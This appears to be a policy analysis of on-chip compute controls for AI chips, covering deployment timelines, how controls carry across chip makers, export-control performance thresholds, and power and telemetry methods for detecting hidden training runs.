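Epoch AI estimates that total computing capacity grew 3.3-fold a year from 2022, but growth has slowed. The total tripled in 2025, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated in November 2026 that it had grown 2.6-fold over the past year. The capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. If additions keep growing about 2.5-fold a year, growth in the total will settle at the same rate, so 2.5 is the best of these values for the next few years.

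Growth could slow further. Epoch AI sees some sign of a slowdown, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia has only recently begun shipping its next generation, Rubin. If growth fell to 1.5-fold a year, a control would take nearly six years to reach 90% coverage, even if every new chip had it.

At 2.5-fold annual growth, controls would take two and a half years to reach 90% coverage. CNAS's figure of four years for deployment therefore looks too long at present, unless "sufficiently widespread" means well above 90%. Reaching 90% in four years would fit growth of about 1.8-fold a year.

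The formula is a little optimistic because it assumes that the control is on all the intended new chips from the first day, while a new generation takes some months to replace the last one. Epoch AI's quarterly sales estimates show that Hopper, the generation that includes the H100, supplied about 8% of the capacity Nvidia sold in the third quarter of 2022 and 92% a year later. By the end of 2023, Hopper chips made up 76% of all the capacity Nvidia had sold since the start of 2022. A control introduced with Hopper would have covered about three-quarters of that capacity in little more than a year, though sales were growing unusually fast at the time. The B300 spread even faster. Nvidia first shipped it in mid-2025, and by January 2026 it brought in most of the company's AI revenue, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

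Epoch AI also found that older generations of Nvidia chips tended to fall below half of the company's total capacity around four years after their introduction. Nvidia's total capacity grew about 2.3-fold a year from 2019, and at that rate the formula gives only ten months. The formula gives a shorter time because it measures from the arrival of the replacement generation, when the old one has already been on sale for two years or more.

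A useful feature may also take years to spread after chips support it. According to Epoch AI, new numeric formats, which let a chip calculate faster by storing numbers in fewer bits, took three to four years to spread. Buyers had a commercial reason to adopt those formats but presumably needed time to adapt their software. A licence check that runs whenever the chip starts would avoid most of this delay, but a meter that the operator has to switch on might not.

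Retirements make coverage rise faster than the formula predicts, because the oldest chips, which lack the control, leave first. The effect is small at today's growth rate. If every chip lasted exactly four years and growth had always been 2.5-fold a year, coverage would be only about two percentage points higher in each of the first three years. With the same chip lifetime but steady growth of 1.5-fold a year, retirements would raise coverage after three years from 70% to 88%.

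### New chips without the control

When growth is fast, new chips that lack the control limit coverage far more than old ones do. If only 65% of new capacity has the control, coverage can never pass 65%. Suppose only Nvidia's chips have it and capacity grows 2.5-fold a year. After three years, 39% of the world's capacity is uncovered. Old chips account for 6 percentage points of that, and new chips from other makers account for 33.

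A regulator with limited time should usually try to get another large maker to adopt the control rather than add it to old chips. Google supplied 976,000 of the roughly 4.5 million H100-equivalents shipped in the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. If Google kept that share and adopted the control along with Nvidia, coverage after three years would be 20 percentage points higher. Adding the control to every old chip would raise coverage by only 6 points.

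If capacity grows 1.5-fold a year, this advantage disappears. After three years, old chips would make up 30% of capacity and new chips without the control 25%, so updating the old chips would be at least as useful.

A law that applies only to exports can cover a much smaller share of computing capacity. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that 72% of AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. If that pattern continued and every exporter to the remaining countries complied, the Chip Security Act would cover about 18% of new capacity. Such low coverage would seriously limit a rule on large training runs, but not efforts to catch smugglers.

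### The old chips do not disappear

Coverage can be high while a huge number of chips remain uncontrolled. When coverage rises from 60% to 94% in the example above, the original 50 million H100-equivalents all still exist, but they make up a smaller share of a larger total.

Delay increases the number of chips without the control. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reported more than 15 million H100-equivalents worldwide in January 2026, and a later estimate put the total for the end of 2025 at about 20 million. At recent growth rates, 2026 will have added another 33 million. If new chips carried the control from January 2027, about 53 million H100-equivalents would lack it. If it started a year later, about 130 million would lack it, assuming 2.5-fold growth. The percentages in the table would be the same in both cases because they depend only on the time since the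 control arrived, so a government that tracked only those percentages could miss how many more chips the delay had left uncovered. The last uncovered chips would also stay in use for a year longer.

Someone trying to avoid the control would need only a tiny part of this stock. In September 2024 the world's largest AI data centre had 100,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI, which is about 0.2% of 53 million. At 40% of a peak of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second each, those chips could complete a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 29 days.

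Such a cluster would fall further behind the leaders each year. The capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and at that rate it would reach about 1.4 million H100-equivalents by December 2026. But a rule based on a fixed number of operations doesn't change as the largest data centres grow. Better algorithms would also let old chips train more capable models, which Ansari counts among the main threats to oversight based on computing power.

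Collecting 100,000 uncontrolled chips without anyone noticing might still be hard, because a few large companies own most of the old stock. But in Epoch AI's data, the owners of about 4.5 million chips are less certain. If each of those chips matched an H100, an evader would need about one in 45 of them. More could become available when cloud companies replace their equipment and sell the old chips. Requiring large owners to report such sales would need no new technology and would help officials track chips that on-chip controls cannot reach.

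### An update now or new circuits later

A firmware update can add controls to chips already in data centres, but controls that need new circuits require new chips. CNAS suggested using both in sequence. Exported chips would first get firmware with an early version of an operating licence, as an extra precaution for sales to places with a high risk of diversion. Next would come chips designed to reveal tampering, which would be enough where inspectors could visit occasionally. Later generations would work towards full tamper-proofing, so inspectors could visit less often.

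Concentrated ownership should make updates quicker to install, because the five hyperscalers could update most of the world's capacity if a version existed for every kind of chip they use. They would want to test each version first, since a faulty one could interrupt thousands of machines. People using smuggled chips would have no reason to install the update. Firmware updates are therefore a good way to start metering at cooperative cloud companies, but they would do little to help find chips that have already gone missing.

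The table compares an update with new circuits, assuming growth of 2.5-fold a year. The update is ready one year after a government decides to require it. It reaches only 30% of existing capacity because some of Nvidia's chips are too old and some owners refuse it. Nvidia then installs it on all its new chips, which supply 65% of new capacity. The new circuits go into 97% of new capacity, the share that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon supplied in the last quarter of 2025. These figures are illustrative, and the 30% is the least certain.

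| Years after the decision | Firmware update | New circuits, 18 months to develop | New circuits, 4 years to develop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 51% | 36% | 0% |
| 3 | 59% | 72% | 0% |
| 4 | 63% | 87% | 0% |
| 5 | 64% | 93% | 58% |
| 6 | 65% | 95% | 81% |

If the circuits took 18 months, they would overtake the update about two and a half years after the decision, so the update's lead would last about a year and a half. If they took four years, its lead would last a little over four years. The circuits eventually overtake the update in this example because more makers adopt them. If Google, AMD and Amazon also issued firmware updates, firmware could reach a similar level.

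The comparison also treats both controls as equally secure, but the firmware control would probably be less secure because an owner with the chip in hand may be able to bypass it. Releasing firmware controls first makes sense, as long as chip makers start work on the circuits at the same time. If they waited to see how well the update worked, the stock of chips without controls in their circuits would keep growing.

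### Whether manufacturing will stay concentrated long enough

Ansari argues that work on hardware controls has to start soon. The controls are practical only while a few companies make nearly all the chips, and Ansari expects that period to last about as long as it would take to develop and deploy them. By CNAS's figures, development and deployment would take five and a half to eight years. If work began in December 2026, the controls would become widespread sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

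The deployment part of that estimate is probably too long, because a control on nearly all new chips would reach 90% coverage in about 2.5 years at today's growth rate. That shortens the total to 4 to 6.5 years, or somewhat longer if a new generation took time to replace the old one.

It is much harder to estimate how long manufacturing will stay concentrated. Huawei is the main accelerator maker outside TSMC's supply chain, and its share of capacity supplied fell from about 5% in the first quarter of 2024, by Epoch AI's estimates, to about 3% in the last quarter of 2025, by Voronoi's. Huawei's sales grew, but the rest of the market grew faster. The evidence is imperfect, because Epoch AI's figures for Huawei are rough and TSMC allegedly made some of Huawei's earlier chips without knowing it. Still, these figures show no sign that concentration is already disappearing.

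Suppose the period of concentration ends once independent Chinese factories supply a quarter of new capacity. Starting from 3%, their share would reach that level in about three and a half years if their output grew twice as fast as everyone else's, for example fivefold a year against 2.5-fold. It would take about six years if their output grew one and a half times as fast, and would never happen if their output only kept pace. The first two cases fit Ansari's claim fairly well and the third does not, so the claim is a reasonable warning but far from established. China's plans to expand production make faster growth possible, but its shortages of memory and modern lithography machines make it hard to achieve.

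The end of concentration would not remove controls from chips already in use, but the fast growth that helps a control spread would then start to lower its coverage. If coverage stood at 97% and the share of new chips with the control dropped to 75%, growth of 2.5-fold a year would reduce coverage to about 84% within one year and about 79% within two. Keeping coverage high would depend on whether Chinese factories also built the control into their chips, which the American government could not require by itself.

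## Whether one control can work across different chips

The highest coverage figures in the previous section are based on the assumption that Google, AMD and Amazon would put the same control on their chips as Nvidia. How hard that would be depends on the control. A location check should carry over to most accelerators, because the chip only has to keep a secret key and sign a message. A meter is much harder to adapt to other chips, because a count from one chip may not mean the same as a count from another. Monitoring from outside the chip avoids some of these problems, but inspectors would probably have to recalibrate it for each new kind of chip.

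### What each control needs from the chip

| Control | What the chip must have | What carries over to other designs | What each designer must still build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location check | A unique key and a fast way to sign | The landmark servers and the timing method | Firmware that signs the reply; a list of public keys |
| Compute meter | A unique key and protected counters | The format of the signed report | The counters, and a conversion to common units |
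| Offline licence | Verified firmware, a meter and permanent memory | The licence format and the regulator's keys | Whatever stops or slows the chip |
| Limit on linked chips | Chip identities and control over every fast link | The list of permitted chips | Checks on its own kind of link |
| Outside monitoring | Nothing | Power meters, billing records | Nothing, but inspectors need new recordings |

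Even the location check isn't quite universal. Signed pings need a security component on the chip, and no single method suits every kind of chip, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*. Slow signing delays the reply, which makes a chip look farther away, so a regulator could set a maximum signing time and leave the rest to the designer.

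Meters need more work because users can reset the performance counters on today's chips, as O'Gara and colleagues point out. A meter for oversight has to keep its total when the power goes off. Flash memory can store the total, but it wears out if the chip writes to it constantly, so O'Gara and colleagues suggest saving the total about once an hour and including a small store of electricity so the chip can save it one last time if the power fails. A designer who has never needed such a part would have to add it.

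Limits on linking chips together are the hardest controls to transfer from one type of chip to another. Nvidia's management software can describe a whole cluster, but other suppliers have their own tools. A network card or switch only receives information about the devices directly connected to it. An owner might also get around a limit on the fast links by sending data through the ordinary processors, though this would slow training.

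### What is known about five makers' chips

| Maker | Key and attestation | Counters | Links between chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Key fused into each H100; signed reports on its firmware | Operations, instructions, memory use, link traffic and power | Encrypted between GPUs on Blackwell |
| AMD | Well documented for its ordinary processors; unclear for its accelerators | Documented for programmers; protection unclear | Its own fast links; support for a limit unclear |
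| Google | Security chips in its servers; a separate key for each TPU unclear | Usage figures for cloud customers; protection unclear | Optical switches that Google's software controls |
| Amazon | Attestation through its Nitro security hardware in the server; a separate key for each Trainium unclear | Usage figures for customers; protection unclear | Its own fast links; support for a limit unclear |
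| Cerebras | Unclear | Unclear | About 900,000 cores already joined on one wafer |

"Unclear" means that the main surveys of hardware oversight don't describe the feature, though the chip may still have it. Ansari describes the H100's keys, start-up checks and counters, but discusses AMD mainly for the protections on its ordinary processors. The makers may publish more details elsewhere or share them only with customers.

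The gaps matter because a verifier would need every maker to provide the same certificates, firmware fingerprints and checks for invalid keys that Nvidia provides for the H100. Even for Nvidia, the best documented of the five, Gu and colleagues had to work out part of the procedure themselves. A regulator planning to cover all five makers should ask for these details before writing a rule.

The Google and Amazon entries also show that a control may fit better in the server than on the accelerator. Amazon could attest a Trainium machine through Nitro without changing the Trainium chip. The attestation would show which software the server had started, but the proof of identity would stay with the original server if someone moved the accelerator to another one.

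Cerebras's wafer-sized chips are a difficult case for a limit on how many chips can be linked together. A limit of 100 would tightly restrict GPU clusters, but 100 linked wafers would make a far larger machine. The rule would have to limit total computing power instead, so someone would have to decide how much of it to count for each wafer and each GPU.

### Why an operation is not the same on every chip

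An accelerator works faster when it stores each number in fewer bits. According to figures cited by Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Nvidia's A100 can do at most 19.5 trillion operations a second on ordinary 32-bit numbers, 312 trillion on 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion on 8-bit integers, a 32-fold range on the same chip.

This is a problem for licences that count clock cycles. At its top clock speed of 1.41 billion cycles a second, an A100 can do about 14,000 operations per cycle in the slowest of these formats and 440,000 in the fastest. A developer who switched from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic could do twice as much work on the same licence. A regulator could assume that everyone uses the fastest format, but that would greatly overestimate the amount of computation in scientific work that needs 32 bits.

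Counting operations directly avoids this, but raises other questions:

- **Zeros.** Nvidia's recent GPUs can skip two of every four multiplications if the model has zeros in the right places, and Nvidia's largest advertised speeds assume this. Cerebras designs its cores to skip multiplications by zero wherever they occur. If half the numbers in a layer are zeros, a Cerebras meter might count half as many operations as a GPU that multiplies them all.
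- **Padding.** Google's recent TPUs multiply in blocks 256 numbers wide. If a layer is only 200 wide, the chip fills the rest with zeros, and 22% of the multiplications do nothing useful. A meter on the circuit would count them anyway.
- **Repeated work.** Training runs data forward through the model and then works backward to adjust it, which takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. If a chip is short of memory, the developer may discard results from the forward pass and calculate them again later. This adds up to a third to the total.

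Repeated work alone could push a model over a regulatory threshold. Suppose a model needs 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train. On chips with plenty of memory, a meter would report that number, which is below the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>. On chips with less memory, repeated calculations could raise the count to 10.7 × 10<sup>24</sup>, which is above the threshold.

The laws also differ in which operations they count. The 2023 US order counted both integer and floating-point operations, while the EU's threshold counts only floating-point ones, in which the chip stores a number's digits and scale separately. On a literal reading, a developer who could train a model using only integers would never reach the EU threshold.

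A regulator could avoid most of these differences by calculating how many operations a model's design and training data require, regardless of how the chip performs them. This is fairer to makers, but the regulator would have to know the design and how much data the developer used. A chip's meter could then be used to check the developer's declared total. A developer who declared 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations would have trouble explaining a reading of 3 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

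### How export rules compare chips

US export rules already compare chips from different makers with a single number, total processing performance. For each number format a chip supports, the exporter multiplies the chip's top speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in the format, then uses the highest result. A combined multiplication and addition counts as two operations, and speeds that depend on skipping zeros do not count.

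An H100 can do 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its score is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. At 16 bits it is half as fast, so the score is the same. Nvidia also advertises 3,958 trillion operations a second for the H100 when it skips zeros, which would double the score if the rules allowed that figure.

Multiplying by the number of bits removes most but not all of the advantage of small formats. In its usual rack, Nvidia's B300 is about as fast as the B200 at 8 bits and about 50% faster at 4 bits. Its score is therefore about 60,000 instead of 40,000, even though it would be no faster than the B200 for a developer who trains in 8-bit numbers.

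The score suits export rules based on what a chip could do, but it would be a poor measure of a training run. Moving from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers would halve the run's score without changing the number of operations, and the resulting model might be almost as good. Regulators therefore need separate measures for hardware and training.

Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) rewrote category 3A090. The category's main part covers chips with at least 4,800 points, as well as chips with at least 1,600 points if they have at least 5.92 points per square millimetre of silicon. The density threshold is meant to keep makers from escaping the rule by selling many small, fast chips. A second part covers somewhat slower or less dense chips.

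Because the rule is based on performance, it also covers chipmakers that regulators have never heard of. A Cerebras wafer, for instance, is far above the 4,800 threshold, so the rule covers it without a special provision for wafers. But a maker can calculate exactly how much to slow a chip down to avoid the rule, as Nvidia has done repeatedly for the Chinese market.

| Chip | First shipped | Score | What Nvidia changed | What happened |
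|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | October 2022 | About 5,000 | Cut the A100's link speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second | Restricted in October 2023 |
| H800 | Late 2022 | About 15,800 | Cut the H100's link speed from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second | Restricted in October 2023 |
| H20 | February 2024 | About 2,370 | Cut the H100's arithmetic speed by 85% | Restricted in April 2025, then allowed again |

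The October 2022 rule applied only to chips that had both a score of at least 4,800 and a link speed of at least 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia therefore slowed its chips' links and left their arithmetic speed almost unchanged. Epoch AI dates the first A800 shipments to the same month as the rule, though the government had warned Nvidia in August. The 2023 version dropped the link-speed test, which brought both chips under control.

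The H20 came out four months later. The second part of 3A090 covers chips with at least 2,400 points, or at least 1,600 points if they also have at least 3.2 points per square millimetre. The H20 has about 2,370 points and a density of 2.9, so it narrowly missed both criteria. It also moves data to and from memory faster than the H100, which makes it much better at running trained models than one would expect from its score.

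Epoch AI estimates that the chips Nvidia redesigned for China made up about 15% of its AI chip sales while they were legal. Nvidia cut the H20's performance much more than the H800's, though. Matching the arithmetic of one H100 takes about 6.7 H20s, which would cost about $82,000 at Epoch AI's estimated 2024 prices, nearly three times as much as the H100. A threshold can therefore make large training runs more expensive even when chipmakers design around it, but only if it measures something that training needs.

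The government sometimes does the reverse and fits a threshold to existing chips. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) began considering exports to China case by case for chips that score below 21,000 and have a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. It gave Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The MI325X scores about 20,900, so officials probably chose the 21,000 limit with that chip in mind. The limit on memory bandwidth also covers the H20's strength, which its score did not reflect.

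If a government required a control on every chip above a certain performance score, makers would have an incentive to sell chips just below it. The best defence is probably to add up the scores of all the chips a customer has. The US Bureau of Industry and Security already makes applicants for export licences state the combined score of each item they want to ship. The limit of 12 million points for data centres that supply Chinese companies works similarly. It allows about 760 H100s or 5,100 H20s, so a customer gains nothing by dividing the same computing power among slower chips.

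A fixed score threshold also covers more products as chips improve. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card, scores about 5,300, and the slightly slower version Nvidia made for China scores about 4,700. A mandate for controls would need either a threshold that rises over time or an exemption for home computers.

### Shared security parts

Chipmakers could avoid some repeated work by using the same design for the root of trust. One such design, Caliptra, is open, and companies can build it into their own processors and accelerators. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia introduced it in 2022 through the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data-centre designs. Caliptra provides keys, start-up checks and attestation, much as the H100's own security hardware does.

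OpenTitan, which Google started and the British non-profit lowRISC manages, began as a separate security chip that sits beside the main processor. It became commercially available in 2024, and Google chose it for Chromebook laptops. It may suit accelerators already in production, because a server maker can add it to the circuit board. But a separate chip would be easier to remove or bypass than a circuit inside the accelerator. According to Ansari, Petrie and colleagues recommend either OpenTitan or Caliptra for their guarantee processor because outsiders can examine the design.

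Three of Caliptra's four founders, Nvidia, Google and AMD, supplied most of the capacity in Epoch AI's estimates. That is promising, but a company can support a project without using it in every product. A regulator would still have to ask which accelerators contain the Caliptra block and whether the maker has turned on all its functions. Amazon was not a founder and has its own Nitro hardware, so a rule should specify what the root of trust must do instead of requiring Caliptra by name.

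Common standards could help one control work across different chip designs. The RATS vocabulary described earlier defines who produces evidence and who checks it. The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), which the H100 uses, specifies how one device requests another's certificates and signed measurements. The request includes a random number that the device must sign, and a location check relies on the same step. A landmark could therefore send nearly the same request to an Nvidia chip as to any other chip that supported the standard, provided the firmware let the request through quickly.

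The standards and shared designs would not give a regulator a working meter, because each designer would still have to build the counters, connect them securely to the root of trust, write the firmware that reads them and publish the correct fingerprints. O'Gara and colleagues warn that even a trustworthy security module gives a wrong answer if another part of the chip sends it false information. For example, if a faulty meter reports half the true number of operations, Caliptra will still sign that number.

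Sharing parts loses some of the protection that comes from varied designs, because a flaw in a Caliptra circuit could affect accelerators from several companies at once. Sharing the root of trust still seems worthwhile, since an open design gets more scrutiny and a small start-up would probably make more mistakes on its own. It would be sensible to vary the parts around it, such as the meters and tamper sensors.

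### Watching from outside the chip

In *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*, the source of the 95% figure mentioned earlier, Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022) used 3,430 labelled jobs from a computing centre at MIT. From readings such as GPU power, temperature and memory use, their software identified which of ten AI model designs was running about 95% of the time. All the jobs were AI jobs, so the test could not show whether the software can tell AI training from a weather simulation, as Ansari's description suggests it can. Nobody in the experiment was trying to hide anything. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), who cite the result in *Governing Through the Cloud*, warn that it may not hold for frontier AI work in a commercial data centre.

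In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) ran AI training, inference and other programs on nine Nvidia GPU models and recorded nine simple readings once a second. Their software distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. They then tested 20 families of disguise, such as mixing training with inference or imitating cryptocurrency mining. The software caught at least 99.6% of disguised training spread over several GPUs. Its worst results, 43–87%, came against new disguises created by someone who had studied how an earlier version worked.

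When they left one GPU model out of the software's training data, the software still recognised undisguised work on that model more than 99% of the time. But software trained on a single home GPU often did worse than chance on data-centre GPUs, so variety in the training data clearly matters. All nine models were Nvidia's, and the same result can't be assumed to hold for a TPU or a Cerebras wafer. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) points out that such software would have to keep up with changes in hardware, programs and algorithms.

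Those readings came from the GPU itself, so an owner who controlled the machine could falsify them. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) explores signals that don't need trusted firmware, such as how long a GPU takes to complete set tasks. Another option is to put a sensor on the power cable. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) reports that measurements of the current going into an Nvidia H200 distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, including for AI models that the software had not seen. Training was recognisable partly from a brief dip in power as the chip updated the model. Disguising it made training 28–69% slower. The study tested only one GPU, so it isn't known whether other designs show the same dip.

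A newer approach may carry over to other chips more easily, because it learns what permitted work looks like on the chip being monitored. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the supply current of an H200 while it was idle or doing inference, and flagged anything that looked different. This caught at least 99.9% of the periods that contained training, without using any examples of training. An inspector could in principle repeat the recording on any accelerator.

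The weakness is that the owner's chip produces the recording used to set the alarm. In one test, Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to a 28-minute recording, and the monitor then missed one kind of hidden training completely and gave no sign that anything was wrong. The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, which is excellent for a single chip. At the same rate, a data centre with 10,000 chips would have more than 1,100 an hour, so inspectors would have to look for patterns across many chips instead of following up each alarm.

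Power readings indicate the type of work better than the amount. Kimpson, Baker and Graham found that the energy an A100 used per operation varied 13.5-fold with the number format alone. An owner could declare work in a format that uses a lot of energy, do it in one that uses less, and spend the difference on secret work. The researchers concluded that a power meter alone sets only a weak limit on hidden computing. The limit is tighter if the verifier can rerun some of the declared work.

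Checking a training run by repeating it also depends on the chip. Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, explain that computers round numbers as they add them, so adding in a different order can change the result slightly. Chips from different makers add in different orders, and the differences build up. An inspector who repeated part of a TPU training run on Nvidia GPUs would probably get a slightly different model even if the developer had been honest. The inspector would need the same kind of chip, or a rule for how large a difference to accept. Ríos and colleagues also looked at the 4,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and for more than 40% of them found no public sign of what hardware was used for training.

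Metering a whole data centre is easier than metering each chip, but it reveals less. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, note that a few standard electricity meters may be enough for a site, while precise readings for each chip could mean altering thousands of servers. With only a site meter, an inspector must estimate how much electricity the cooling, network and ordinary processors use, and each estimate adds error. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) looks for the regular rhythm of training in a site's total power use, but it tests the method on simulated readings.

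Network monitoring would vary even more between makers. Chips used for training constantly exchange data, in a pattern that can reveal a training run. Nvidia's usual rack connects 72 GPUs through its own fast links, while Google can connect 9,216 TPUs. Traffic over those links does not pass through the data centre's ordinary network, so a monitor there might detect heavy traffic from a training run on 9,000 Nvidia GPUs and very little from the same run on one group of TPUs.

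Cloud billing records are the easiest control to apply across different chips, because every provider has to record how many chips a customer rents and for how long. Suppose a customer used a million hours of H100 time and a million hours of Trainium2 time. At full speed on 16-bit numbers, the H100s could have done 3.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations and the Trainium2s about 2.4 × 10<sup>24</sup>. The total of 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> is below the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>, so the customer cannot have reached it with 16-bit training, and nobody needs to inspect the chips. With 8-bit training, the maximum would be about twice as high, which is above the threshold, so the regulator would have to ask more questions.

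Records can rule out a large training run in this way, but they can't prove that one took place, because a customer with enough chip hours for 10<sup>26</sup> operations may have used them all to answer users' questions. Power readings and billing records also can't show which model a customer trained, what data went into it or whether the customer continued the training somewhere else. A developer could train one model with 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations at Google and another 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> at Oracle. Each company's records would be accurate and show a total below the threshold. A regulator would notice the combined total only by adding the two together and knowing that both accounts belonged to the same developer.
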